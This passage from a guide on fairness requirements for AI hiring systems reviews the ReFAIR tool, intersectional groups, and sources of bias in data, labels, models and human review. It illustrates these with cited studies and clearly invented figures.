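Looking through an ontology by hand is slow, and a team in a hurry may not do it. Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024), in *ReFAIR*, built a tool that does the looking up. It takes a user story as input and recommends the sensitive characteristics that the developers should consider when they implement it. The tool works in four steps:

1. It converts the user story into a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that a program can compare it with other texts.
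2. A classifier assigns the story to one of 34 fields of use, such as education or political science.
3. A second classifier picks the machine-learning tasks that developers might use to implement the story, from a set of 25. It can pick several.
4. The tool looks up the characteristics that the Fabris ontology links to the field and those it links to the tasks, and recommends the ones that appear in both.

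In the paper's example story, a marketer wants to find customers with similar preferences in order to send them personalised messages. ReFAIR assigns the story to "Finance & Marketing", for which the ontology has six characteristics: activity (a person's work), age, gender, geography, race and sex. One of the tasks ReFAIR identifies is clustering, which means grouping similar cases.

Suppose clustering were the only task. Its list has no "activity", so the intersection is

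{activity, age, gender, geography, race, sex} ∩ {characteristics for clustering} = {age, gender, geography, race, sex}.

The intersection excludes a person's kind of work, although it could easily affect which financial offers they receive. In the paper's own run, however, "activity" is kept. The tool had also identified anomaly detection and representation learning as possible tasks, so it presumably pools the lists for all the tasks before taking the intersection.

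The tool also drops characteristics that are missing from the domain list. Ethnicity, financial status, caste and skin tone each appear in at least one of the task lists printed in the paper, but a finance team would never see them because the finance list lacks them. A lender in India would get no prompt about caste, although the ontology links caste to education. Ethnicity is dropped only because the column in the finance datasets is named "race". A lender may have a good reason to consider financial status, but the tool drops it only because it is not labelled as sensitive in any finance dataset in the ontology.

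Recommending only the characteristics on both lists is a strange choice, because Ferrara and colleagues would rather give users some irrelevant characteristics than miss relevant ones. They deliberately let the second classifier pick many tasks for that reason, and by the same reasoning they could have recommended every characteristic on either list.

### What the results for ReFAIR show

Ferrara and colleagues had no suitable collection of real user stories, so they generated stories with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5. They prompted it with the name of a task or technique and a list of fields. One researcher checked each story and removed about 3,000, which left 12,401. Then 150 practitioners, who weren't told where the stories came from, rated a sample of 375. Their average scores for realism, clarity and usefulness were about 4 out of 5 or higher.

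On these stories, the best classifier for the field of use reached an F1 score of 98%, and the best one for tasks reached 90%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.) The final recommendations matched the answer key exactly for 11,969 stories, or about 97%, though a summary box in the same paper gives 90%. In most of the remaining stories, the recommendations and the key differed by more than two characteristics.

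The answer key for these numbers came from the same ontology as the recommendations. Ferrara and colleagues say that if the tool classifies a story correctly, its recommendation is correct by definition. An exact match therefore shows only that the tool classified the story correctly. If the ontology has no entry for disability in some field, the tool can leave disability out and still score an exact match.

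Some classification mistakes also don't lower the final score. The paper's lists for regression, clustering and data summarization all share the same five characteristics with the finance list, so the tool could confuse one of these tasks with another and still score an exact match. This probably helps explain why the final score is higher than the score for classifying tasks.

The stories may also have been easier than real ones. The prompts named a field and a technique, and the stories often repeat them. The marketer in the example wants to use "nearest neighbor search", a term few recruiters would put in a user story.

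Ferrara and colleagues tried the tool on requirements written by people. They recruited 20 machine-learning engineers from their own contacts, gave each a description of a problem and collected 119 requirements. There was no answer key, so the researchers could judge the output only by reading it. They concluded that the exercise confirmed the tool's value, but they also noticed that engineers who did not know the field wrote vaguer requirements, which the tool handled badly. This is a serious weakness, because teams that don't know their field need the list most.

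ReFAIR's components are now old. A current language model could read a user story, suggest characteristics and give a reason for each one, without being limited to a fixed set of 34 fields. It could also take the local law into account, which Ferrara and colleagues left out. Such a tool would need a better test than ReFAIR had, with stories from real projects and an answer key written by people who had not seen the tool's suggestions. It might also give different answers on different days. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) repeated the same multiple-choice questions to six language models and found that they differed in how consistently they answered. A team that asks a model for characteristics should therefore ask several times and keep every characteristic it suggests.

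### Groups defined by more than one characteristic

Most of these lists have one characteristic per line, and a system can pass a check on every line while it fails people who belong to two groups at once. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Suppose that the invented company has a later year in which its figures for qualified applicants are as follows:

| Invented figures | Qualified | Qualified and invited | True positive rate |
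|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Women 45 and over | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Men under 45 | 700 | 270 | 39% |
| Men 45 and over | 700 | 360 | 51% |

The company invited 45% of qualified applicants of each sex to interview (270 of 600 women and 630 of 1,400 men). It also invited 45% of each age group (450 of the 1,000 qualified applicants under 45 and 450 of the 1,000 older ones). Separate reports on sex and age would therefore show no disparity. But qualified women over 45 had a 30% chance of an interview, half that of younger women and well below that of men over 45.

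Results for language models suggest that a team can't predict the treatment of combined groups from a general rule about stereotypes. When a question contained enough information to answer it, the six models that Boufaied and colleagues tested were more accurate if the right answer fitted a stereotype about race and social class. For race and gender, five of the six were more accurate when the right answer went against the stereotype. The tests used quiz questions rather than hiring decisions, but the results are a reason to examine each combination separately.

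Checking every combination is impractical. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability make 60 groups. The invented company's 2,000 qualified applicants would average 33 to a group, with far fewer in some, and rates for such small groups are unreliable. The team has to be selective, and the best reason to include a combination is that someone can describe how the harm would happen. For example, a 50-year-old woman applying to the invented company may have taken a career break in her thirties and earned her degree before the courses recruiters now look for existed. The list should explicitly include older women, along with any combination that applicants raised in their interviews.

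### Using the lists as prompts

Taxonomies thus have several gaps. They reflect what researchers had data on, treat characteristics one at a time, and can miss groups that matter only in one country or town. They also go out of date, and the Fabris ontology, which dates from 2022, does not cover groups that became a concern later. Magalhães and colleagues describe knowledge about fairness as scattered across law, ethics and technology, and no single list brings it together.

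A defender of taxonomies can reply that these are faults only if a team treats a list as final. Ferrara and colleagues present ReFAIR as an assistant to the requirements engineer, not a replacement. A list used as a prompt does not have to be complete. It is worth an hour's reading if it reminds the invented company of one characteristic that nobody had mentioned. Specialists can also fill gaps in a list. Boufaied and colleagues cite a project that consulted sociologists and human rights experts and then built test questions on colorism, colonial bias and disability, which earlier tests had mostly neglected.

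I find no fault in the logic of that reply, but it depends on how people behave.

A team that receives six characteristics from a tool with a reported accuracy of 97% may well not look for more. The team is safer if it first writes its own list, from the law and its interviews, and then consults taxonomies. It should add every characteristic that appears in any source and record a reason for each one it removes.

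Those reasons have to come from the project itself. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, says in a discussion paper that choices such as fairness metrics and thresholds cannot be entirely standardised and must fit the context of use, the available data and the objectives. The same applies to the list of groups. The invented company might remove skin tone because its model and recruiters see only a written form. If it later adds video interviews, that reason no longer holds, and skin tone goes back on the list.

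## Finding sources of bias in the data and the model

Once a team knows which groups are at risk, it can check each step of the system, from the first record to the final score, for ways those groups could lose out. It also has to identify the kind of bias it has found, because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher's model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women than in men because the training data included too few women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker's model for rating technician job applicants was trained on scores that people gave to earlier CVs, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more examples from women, but nothing changes,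 because the original scores were unfair to women and so are the scores on the new examples.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm in the order they arise: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. The first six arise in the data or the model, while deployment bias comes from how people use the model's output.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gives public bodies a longer list of about 40 biases, sorted by whether they come from the world, the data, the design of the system, the institutions around it or the way people think. Leslie and colleagues want a team to go through the list at each stage of a project, write down which biases could affect its system, and record what it will do about each. The shorter list is easier to remember, but the longer one has useful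 separate entries for problems such as missing data and the choice of label, which Suresh and Guttag include in broader categories.

For the data, the invented company's notes might look like this:

| Source | Question | Evidence to demand | Requirement that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Who got these jobs in the past, and what kept others out? | Yearly hiring figures by group, accounts from staff | Training data must exclude the years when the company refused part-time staff |
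| Sampling | Who will apply but is rare or missing in the records? | Group counts for past and current applicants, and for abandoned forms | Nobody may use the model for a type of job that the records do not cover |
| Measurement | Does an entry mean the same thing for everyone? | A definition of each field, the share of blanks by group | A blank in an optional field must not lower a score |
| Label | Who decided this outcome, and on what grounds? | Independent ratings of a random sample of applications | The company must calculate true positive rates from those ratings |

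### An unequal past and an incomplete sample

Data can contain historical bias even when every record is accurate. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which many language programs use. Embeddings built from ordinary text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those built from one decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes. A program that reads CVs could pick up such associations.

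Collecting more data of the same kind won't remove an unwanted historical pattern. Suresh and Guttag suggest over- or under-sampling some cases so that the training data no longer reflect it. This deliberately departs from the historical record, so the team should write down what it changed and why.

Sampling causes a different problem, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. The records may come from the wrong population, as when a model built on data from Boston is used in Indianapolis. A group may be small even in a perfectly representative sample. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few examples from which to learn about pregnancy. Data collection may also miss people, as when only patients who seemed seriously ill were tested for an infection. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States,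 compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were worse at recognising some things, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from countries with few images in the collection.

Choosing which fields to use can also exclude people. Leslie and colleagues describe a model that selects patients for cervical screening if their records say "female" and give an age between 25 and 64. It misses transgender men who have a cervix but whose records say "male". Collecting more data would not include them unless the rule changed. The case is illustrative, but a team can look for the same fault by asking whom each filter wrongly excludes.

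It can be hard to tell a sampling problem from a problem with the labels. Amazon built a recruiting tool using ten years of CVs, from a time when men dominated the technology industry, and discovered in 2015 that it favoured men for software jobs. *Investigating Sources and Effects of Bias in AI-Based Systems* (De Buitlear, Byrne and colleagues) treats this as sampling bias. That may be right, but if the tool learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions, adding more CVs from women would not have removed any bias in those decisions. A team can add data from the disadvantaged group in stages and see whether that group's selection rate rises. If it doesn't, the team should examine the labels next.

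### Measurement

Developers cannot directly record most of the information a model needs, so they measure a stand-in. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways this goes wrong. The stand-in may be too simple, as when a college treats average grades as a complete measure of a student's success. The method of measurement may differ between groups. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, they will record more errors there even if the workers are equally careful. Finally, the same method may be less accurate for some people. For example, diagnoses are a poor record of who has a painful condition if doctors underdiagnose it in women.

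Risk scores such as COMPAS use arrests as a measure of crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same behaviour is more likely to lead to an arrest there.

Missing entries can mislead a model too. In another of Leslie and colleagues' illustrative cases, a hospital model predicts which patients are likely to need emergency readmission. Poorer patients have had less care from family doctors, so their medical records contain less, which the model treats as a sign of low risk. Doctors who rely on the score may discharge them too early. The invented company should ask how its model handles an empty "professional memberships" field, and whether some applicants leave it empty because they could not afford the fees.

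### When the label is wrong

The label deserves the most attention because developers both train and test the model against it. Suppose that in another year at the invented company, recruiters invited 50% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody who was unqualified. The labels mark 700 men and 240 women as positive. The company then trains a model that reproduces these labels perfectly.

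| Invented figures | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 1,400 |
| Labelled positive | 240 | 700 |
| Recommended by the model | 240 | 700 |
| True positive rate, measured against the labels | 240/240 = 100% | 700/700 = 100% |
| True positive rate, measured against real qualification | 240/600 = 40% | 700/1,400 = 50% |

The model's predictions match the labels perfectly, so by that measure it treats women and men alike. In reality, it misses 60% of qualified women and 50% of qualified men, a 10-point gap that is twice the company's five-point limit. Developers cannot detect this with any test that uses the same labels.

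More records would not help either. If the company found another 3,000 applications from women, judged by the same recruiters, it would have 1,200 qualified women and 480 positive labels, still 40%. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, *s* is the function that draws a sample from the population, and *t* is the function that turns the real quality (here, being qualified) into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s* but leaves the fault in *t* uncorrected.

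A suitable requirement would be an annual review in which people who took no part in the original decisions rate a random sample of all applications, including rejected ones, against written criteria. The company would then calculate true positive rates from their ratings.

The raters could have the same preferences as the recruiters. Warning them about bias is a weak safeguard. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions in its guidance on bias in AI that being aware of a bias does not ensure that people can control it. Hiding applicants' names, the recruiters' decisions and the model's scores from the raters is safer. The company can also give some of the applicants a short work task and check whether the ratings predict how well women and men do on it.

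Rating applications takes time, and a small sample reveals only large gaps. If the company rates 500 applications from women and 500 from men, it will find about 100 qualified people of each sex. With so few, chance alone could shift the measured gap by more than ten points. To check a five-point limit, the company would have to rate several thousand applications or combine ratings from several years.

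### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known real case of a badly chosen label is a commercial algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. It predicted health care costs, which health systems used to measure who needed extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It was of a type that affected millions of patients in the United States.

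Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. Among those rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

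Even perfectly accurate cost records could have caused this. What a health system spends on a patient depends on whether the patient can get to a doctor as well as on illness. Leslie and colleagues point to patients who can't take time off work or find transport, and to communities that distrust hospitals because of past mistreatment. An insurer could reasonably have used the same label to forecast its budget.

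Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The two sides then looked for a better label for the model to predict. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that they combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions a patient would have, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. That figure describes a rebuilt algorithm and doesn't show how many Black patients later received more care.

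A team can make this comparison before training a model by listing the possible labels and checking how each one varies among people who are equal in the respect that matters. The invented company could use past invitations, job offers or performance reviews after a year. Performance is closest to what the company wants to know, but reviews exist only for people it hired and depend on managers' judgment. None of these labels is free of bias, so the requirement should state which one the company chose, why, and which independent measure the company will use to check it.

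### Whether documentation helps

A developer who receives a file of 10,000 labelled applications may not know who made the decisions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document about its origins and proper use. The document usually covers why the data were created, what they contain, how they were collected, cleaned and labelled, what uses they suit, and how they are distributed and maintained. Leslie and colleagues recommend a similar "data factsheet" that also records the team's judgments, for instance on whether the data are representative and recent enough.

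Some experimental evidence supports the use of datasheets. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave machine-learning engineers a problem to solve with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Only some of them had a datasheet. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and they relied heavily on the datasheet to understand these issues.

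The result supports asking for a datasheet, though it concerns ethical issues in general, including privacy, not just bias. Boyd separates noticing a problem from the later steps of understanding its particulars and deciding what to do, and an engineer might be good at noticing problems and still use the data. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more reflective than they would be on an ordinary working day.

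A datasheet also depends on what its writer knows. If the invented company's human resources department believes that its recruiters have always been fair, it will describe the labels only as "interview decisions". The company could require the datasheet to state who made each decision, what criteria they had, whether those criteria changed over the years, and whether anyone has independently checked the decisions. Recording that nobody has checked them would also be useful.

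### From the data to the model

A team with sound data can still build a model that disadvantages a group. These are the invented company's notes on the model:

| Source | Question | Evidence to demand | Requirement that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whose errors barely affect the figure that training improves? | Error rates by group for several candidate models | Whoever chooses the model must see those rates first |
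| Proxies | Which inputs reveal a sensitive characteristic? | The results of a proxy test | Each such input needs a written, job-related justification |
| Unlike groups | Does a score mean the same thing in every group? | The share of qualified people at each score, by group | At equal scores, these shares must not differ by more than an agreed amount |
| Cut-off | Who falls just below it? | True positive rates at several cut-offs | Nobody may move the cut-off without recalculating the rates |
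| Evaluation data | Do the test cases resemble future applicants? | The make-up of the test data and the origin of their labels | The test data must match the mix of recent applicants |
| Bought-in model | What can the supplier show, and what can the buyer test? | The supplier's results by group, the buyer's own trial | The supplier must announce new versions before they take effect |

### What training rewards

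Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible overall, which gives small groups little weight. The invented company has 40 qualified applicants with a declared disability. Rejecting all 40 would lower a model's accuracy across 10,000 applications by only 0.4 percentage points, a difference that a developer choosing between two models might not notice.

Decisions that seem unrelated to fairness can make this worse. Suresh and Guttag call this "learning bias" and cite two findings. Differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data, also reduces the influence of rare cases, so the model does worse on under-represented groups. Compressing a model so that it needs less computation reduces its capacity, and it loses more of what it has learned about rare features than about common ones. If the invented company's developers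 plan to compress their model, they should compare error rates by group before and after.

Disabled applicants can be treated unfairly even when error rates are equal across groups. NIST explains that US disability law often concerns "screen out", where a disability causes someone to do badly in an assessment and lose a job opportunity. An employer may have to change the process for that one person. A test that compares group averages can miss screen out, and closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it. The company therefore needs a requirement that any applicant can ask for a different form of assessment, whatever the group averages are.

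### Testing for proxies

The invented company's legal table contained guesses about which fields carry information about sex, age or religion. When the data arrive, the team can test these guesses. It removes the sensitive characteristic from the inputs and trains a second model to predict that characteristic from the remaining inputs. If the second model can predict sex in applications it was not trained on, the inputs contain proxies for sex. The team then removes inputs one at a time, and in combination, to find out which ones the prediction depends on.

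Suppose that 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have an employment gap of more than a year. That gives 1,200 women and 700 men with a gap, so women are 63% of the people with a gap but only 30% of all applicants. The gap is therefore a proxy for gender, but accuracy, the usual measure of success, hardly shows it. Guessing "man" every time would be right for 70% of applicants, and guessing from the employment gap would be right for 75%. A better measure is how often the second model ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Chance gives 50%, and the employment gap alone gives 65%, counting ties as half.

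Leslie and colleagues describe a method that builds this test into training. While the main model learns its task, a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the sensitive characteristic from the main model's internal representation of each case. Training continues until the adversary can't predict the characteristic.

The proxy test has several limits:

- It works only for characteristics that the company records, and the 200 applicants with a declared disability are probably too few to train a reliable second model.
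- A failure to predict may only mean that the second model was too weak. Leslie and colleagues discuss a medical system that could identify patients' race from scans, which expert radiologists could not do. People looking at those scans would have declared them free of proxies.
- Success shows that the information is there, not that the screening model uses it. The team has to check separately, for example by training the model with and without the employment gap and comparing whom it recommends.
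- A proxy may also be a good reason for a decision. If the job requires a nursing qualification that more women hold, the qualification will help to predict sex, and the company should keep it.

The last of these is the hardest to deal with, because no statistical test can settle it. If nobody can show that the employment gap helps predict how well people do the job, the team should remove it. Removing it will not correct the labels, though. A model trained on the recruiters' old decisions may still reproduce them in other ways, so the team should run the test again after every removal.

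### One model for unlike groups

Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" for the harm that results when a single model is applied to people for whom the same inputs mean different things. They cite a study of Twitter posts by young people with gang links in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, who saw meanings that general language tools missed. Certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and some phrases that looked like threats were lyrics by a local rapper.

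In hiring, "five years of experience" may describe very different amounts of work for full-time and part-time staff. The team can look for such differences as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by comparing people with equal scores. Suppose independent raters review the invented company's applicants who score between 60 and 69, and judge 40% of the women and 25% of the men to be qualified. The score then understates women's ability in that range.

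Hiding sex from the model will probably not fix this, because the model would still apply one rule to two groups that need different ones. Suresh and Guttag suggest models that take group differences into account. That may be uncontroversial in medicine, but an employer that scored women and men by different rules might be breaking the law. The company would do better to look for the missing fact, such as hours worked per week, and add it to the data for everyone.

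### Cut-offs

Many models produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is high enough. Suppose the invented company invites everyone at or above a cut-off, and its qualified applicants score as follows:

| Invented figures | Qualified women (600) | Qualified men (1,400) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 80 or more | 210 (35%) | 630 (45%) | 10 points |
| Score 70 or more | 390 (65%) | 980 (70%) | 5 points |

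The same model just meets the company's five-point limit with a cut-off of 70 but exceeds it with a cut-off of 80. A lower cut-off means more interviews, including more with unqualified people, so the company has to weigh this against fairness, and should do so openly. If a manager later raises the cut-off to save time in a busy month, a system that passed its fairness test may no longer meet the requirement.

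### Unsuitable evaluation data

Developers often judge a model by its results on a standard test set. If the test set contains few members of some group, the model can perform badly on that group and still score well overall. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets for face analysis. Commercial products that did very badly on these women's faces had passed such tests. After researchers reported the problem, developers began using more balanced test sets.

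Test data with equal numbers from every group can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, examined methods for making large language models fairer when the models predict people's income, reoffending or credit default. Earlier studies had reported good results, but had used test sets with equal proportions of each group and each outcome. Li and colleagues found that measured fairness was 36.2% to 138.4% better on balanced test sets than on realistic ones.

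For example, suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another will repay a loan, and a model predicts repayment perfectly. Its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points on realistic data, but on a test set in which half of each group repays, the same model selects 50% of both groups.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different purposes. A team needs enough people from each small group to measure how the model treats them, which may mean adding extra cases. It also needs a realistic mix of people to predict what will happen to the actual applicants. The invented company should therefore report error rates for each group from a sample with enough people in that group, and selection rates from a sample that resembles last year's applications. Neither measurement will be very useful if the labels in the test set are the recruiters' old decisions.

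### Bought-in and general-purpose models

Many companies will buy a screening product, or send applications to a general-purpose language model with instructions on how to rate them, instead of training their own model. They then cannot inspect the training data, and may not be able to learn which features of an application raise its rating. A general-purpose model is trained on a large part of the internet, which no datasheet could describe in useful detail.

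Leslie and colleagues make the buyer responsible for ensuring that the supplier can show how it dealt with bias, both in building the product and in the product's results. They also advise against using a model that is too complex to assess for discrimination. The invented company should ask for results by group and for the kinds of jobs and applicants the supplier tested, since figures for American software engineers would be weak evidence of how the product treats care workers in Leeds. It should also ask where the labels in those tests came from.

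The hospital algorithm shows that an outsider can find bias without the supplier's training data. Comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses exposed the bias, and a hospital with both sets of data could have done the same. Likewise, the invented company can run its independently rated sample of applications through any product it is considering and calculate the true positive rates, provided the contract allows this.

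A general-purpose language model did not learn from the company's recruiters, so it does not start with their particular preferences. But developers often put a few past cases in the model's instructions as examples to improve its answers, and if those cases are the recruiters' decisions, they can reintroduce the recruiters' bias. The requirements should therefore cover the instructions as well as the model, and forbid examples that nobody has independently rated.

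Li and colleagues' results also give a buyer reason to doubt that a language model is the fairer choice. They compared eight established methods of reducing bias in conventional models with eight for language models, which mostly worked by choosing such examples carefully. The conventional methods scored 48.3% to 59.6% better on fairness, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher. Training the language model further on the full data narrowed the difference but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

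Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, though Li and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger models. A more serious limitation for hiring is that the data were tables of facts about people, whereas CVs are free text. Language models handle free text much better than conventional models do, so the accuracy result may not carry over. Free text also gives a model more clues to sensitive characteristics, such as membership of a women's football club.

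Boufaied and colleagues' results on race and gender showed that bias in language models does not always follow stereotypes. The company should therefore set limits that apply in both directions, so that a model with a ten-point gap fails whether it favours women or men. A model may also give different answers to the same question. An applicant's chance of an interview should not depend on which answer the model happens to give, so the company should score each application in its trial several times and limit how far the scores may vary.

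A supplier can also replace the model behind a service while the buyer's own software stays the same. Results from the old model are then no longer evidence about the new one. The buyer needs advance notice of each change, time to repeat its trial, and the right to keep the old model until the new one has passed.

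## Finding sources of bias in the decision process

A model can meet every requirement on its data and scores and still contribute to unfair decisions. Recruiters at the invented company may follow a wrong score or ignore a correct one. The model never scores some people, and the recruiters' decisions may become next year's training data.

### When people follow the score

Companies often rely on a human reviewer to catch a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch such bias. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, screened CVs for 16 occupations, half of them well paid (such as sales engineer) and half badly paid (such as housekeeper). Each scenario had five candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants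 had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview.

In the first scenario, participants had no help. In the others they saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which were either balanced between the two groups, moderately biased (at rates taken from real language models) or completely one-sided. For the well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | Chance of choosing two white candidates and one other, rather than the reverse |
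|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Picking three of the four suitable candidates always favours one group. The 90% is how often the choice favoured white candidates, not the share of the people chosen who were white. It corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for white candidates and 55% for the others, compared with about 75% for both without a recommendation. This is still a very large effect, and it went in whichever direction the AI favoured.

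Participants who thought the recommendations were poor were still influenced by some of them, and hiring experience made no clear difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly someone links two ideas, here race and social status. Their choices followed stereotypes less, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is a weak basis for relying on bias training.

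The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting it break the tie. They also saw too few scenarios to notice a pattern and had no stake in who got the job. But near-ties are common wherever there are more qualified applicants than interviews. In one year, for example, the fictional company had 2,000 qualified applicants and invited only 940 people to interview.

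People defer less in some other settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases, and several studies in which judges often overrode recommendations. A team therefore can't assume either that its users will follow the score or that they will resist it.

The invented company could find out whether the score changes recruiters' decisions by hiding it for a random tenth of applications. Suppose recruiters agree with the model's recommendation 80% of the time when they can't see it and 95% when they can. The score is then changing many of their decisions, and the company can check whether it changes them for the better.

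### When people override the score

Overriding a model can correct its mistakes, but it can also introduce bias if people do it more readily for one group. *Man and machine* reports that in one study, race, age, employment and marital status predicted when sentences departed from algorithmic advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which describes a field experiment in college admissions, cites research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. It also cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

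Selective overriding can be hard to see when every override is a good decision. With a cut-off of 70, the invented company's model recommended 65% of qualified women (390 of 600) and 70% of qualified men (980 of 1,400), a gap that just met the five-point limit. Suppose that recruiters invite everyone the model recommends, plus 6 qualified women and 70 qualified men who scored below the cut-off. The true positive rates rise to 66% for women and 75% for men, which widens the gap to nine points. A manager who reviewed the overrides one at a time would approve them all, because all 76 applicants deserved an interview. The company therefore has to count, by group, the overrides that invite applicants and those that reject them.

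Human discretion can also make decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Staff who had an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the researchers estimated the algorithm would have produced alone. They also did better than staff without the algorithm. Removing human discretion could therefore have made some disparities worse, so it makes sense to measure selective overriding before restricting it.

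Recruiters may also decide whether to look at the recommendations at all. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a recruiting firm where recruiters make this choice for each job, often based on its industry and how hard it seems to fill. Such a company has two selection processes, and its overall rates could hide a problem in either. It should calculate the rates separately for jobs where recruiters used the recommendations and jobs where they didn't.

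### Access, reading order and feedback

Bias can arise before anyone is scored, if some people hear about a job and others don't. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii et al., 2026) analysed recruitment at two organisations and found several ways this could happen. One organisation might fill a post internally without comparing the candidate with external ones. The other could appoint student assistants without advertising. Candidates might also learn the screening questions in advance from someone they know. If an organisation uses a language model to write its interview questions, candidates who practise with the same model may become familiar with the kind of question it produces.

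A recruiter who has read 80 applications may judge the next one differently from the first. Broccia and colleagues suggest randomising the order and spreading the work over several sessions. Randomising stops the effects of tiredness from falling mainly on one group, though it doesn't reduce the tiredness itself. Randomising matters more when a model is involved, because software often sorts applications by score. If the invented company's model underrates women, more of their applications will be near the bottom of the list, where recruiters read quickly or not at all. The recruiters would then unintentionally add to the model's bias.

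The effects can last beyond a single year if the company retrains its model on the latest invitations, because those labels will partly reflect the old model's scores. In the example where agreement rose from 80% to 95%, the model would appear 15 percentage points more accurate against the new labels even though it had not improved. A developer might take the increase as evidence that the system was working well. The applications with hidden scores help here too, because the model could not have influenced those decisions. Those decisions can still reflect the recruiters' own bias, so the company also needs the independent ratings it uses to check its labels.

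People may also adopt the model's preferences. Broccia and colleagues cite research in which exposure to biased AI judgments influenced and amplified people's own biases. If this happens in recruitment, recruiters' judgment would not immediately recover after a biased model is turned off.

### Fairness Hazard Analysis

These problems occur at different steps and involve different people, so a team needs an orderly way to look for them. Broccia and colleagues developed Fairness Hazard Analysis for this purpose. They adapted it from preliminary hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to look for dangers before a detailed design exists. A fairness hazard is a condition at a step of a process that could lead to unfair treatment. People who know the process and people who know about bias carry out the method's four steps together.

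In **Step A**, the team models the process by drawing a diagram of the activities and decisions, who performs each one, and what information passes between them. The invented company's diagram would run from an applicant opening the form, through scoring, reading and invitation, to storing each decision for retraining. After trying the method, Broccia and colleagues advise teams to also ask about existing safeguards and exceptions at this step. Otherwise, teams may propose a control that already exists or overlook people who get in by another route.

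**Step B is to examine each step for hazards.** Broccia and colleagues use the causes of "fairness debt" as prompts. *Software Fairness Debt* (2024) introduced this idea by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Unaddressed fairness problems likewise build up and become harder to fix. However, as *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) points out, technical debt mainly makes a team's own work less efficient, while fairness debt can harm people outside the team. For example, a company that postpones a check on its recruiters saves time, but much of the resulting harm falls on its applicants.

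There are eight root causes:

- cognitive bias, from people's own assumptions
- requirements bias, from elicitation that is incomplete or leaves people out
- design bias, from choices about the system's structure or interface
- historical bias, from old data that reproduce past inequities
- training bias, from unrepresentative data
- model bias, from simplifications or parameter settings
- testing bias, from tests that ignore fairness
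- societal bias, from inequality in the wider setting.

When the invented company's team reaches the step where a recruiter reads an application, it might consider "cognitive bias" and ask whether recruiters trust the score too much. It might then consider "design bias" and notice that the screen shows the score in large type above the application. When it considers "testing bias", it might find that the developers tested the model but never tested recruiters using it.

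Broccia and colleagues found that these prompts did not cover every hazard in the processes they studied. That is unsurprising, since the list was written for software development. It would hardly lead anyone to ask whether a candidate had heard the screening questions from a friend. (A later section covers prompts in the form of a checklist.)

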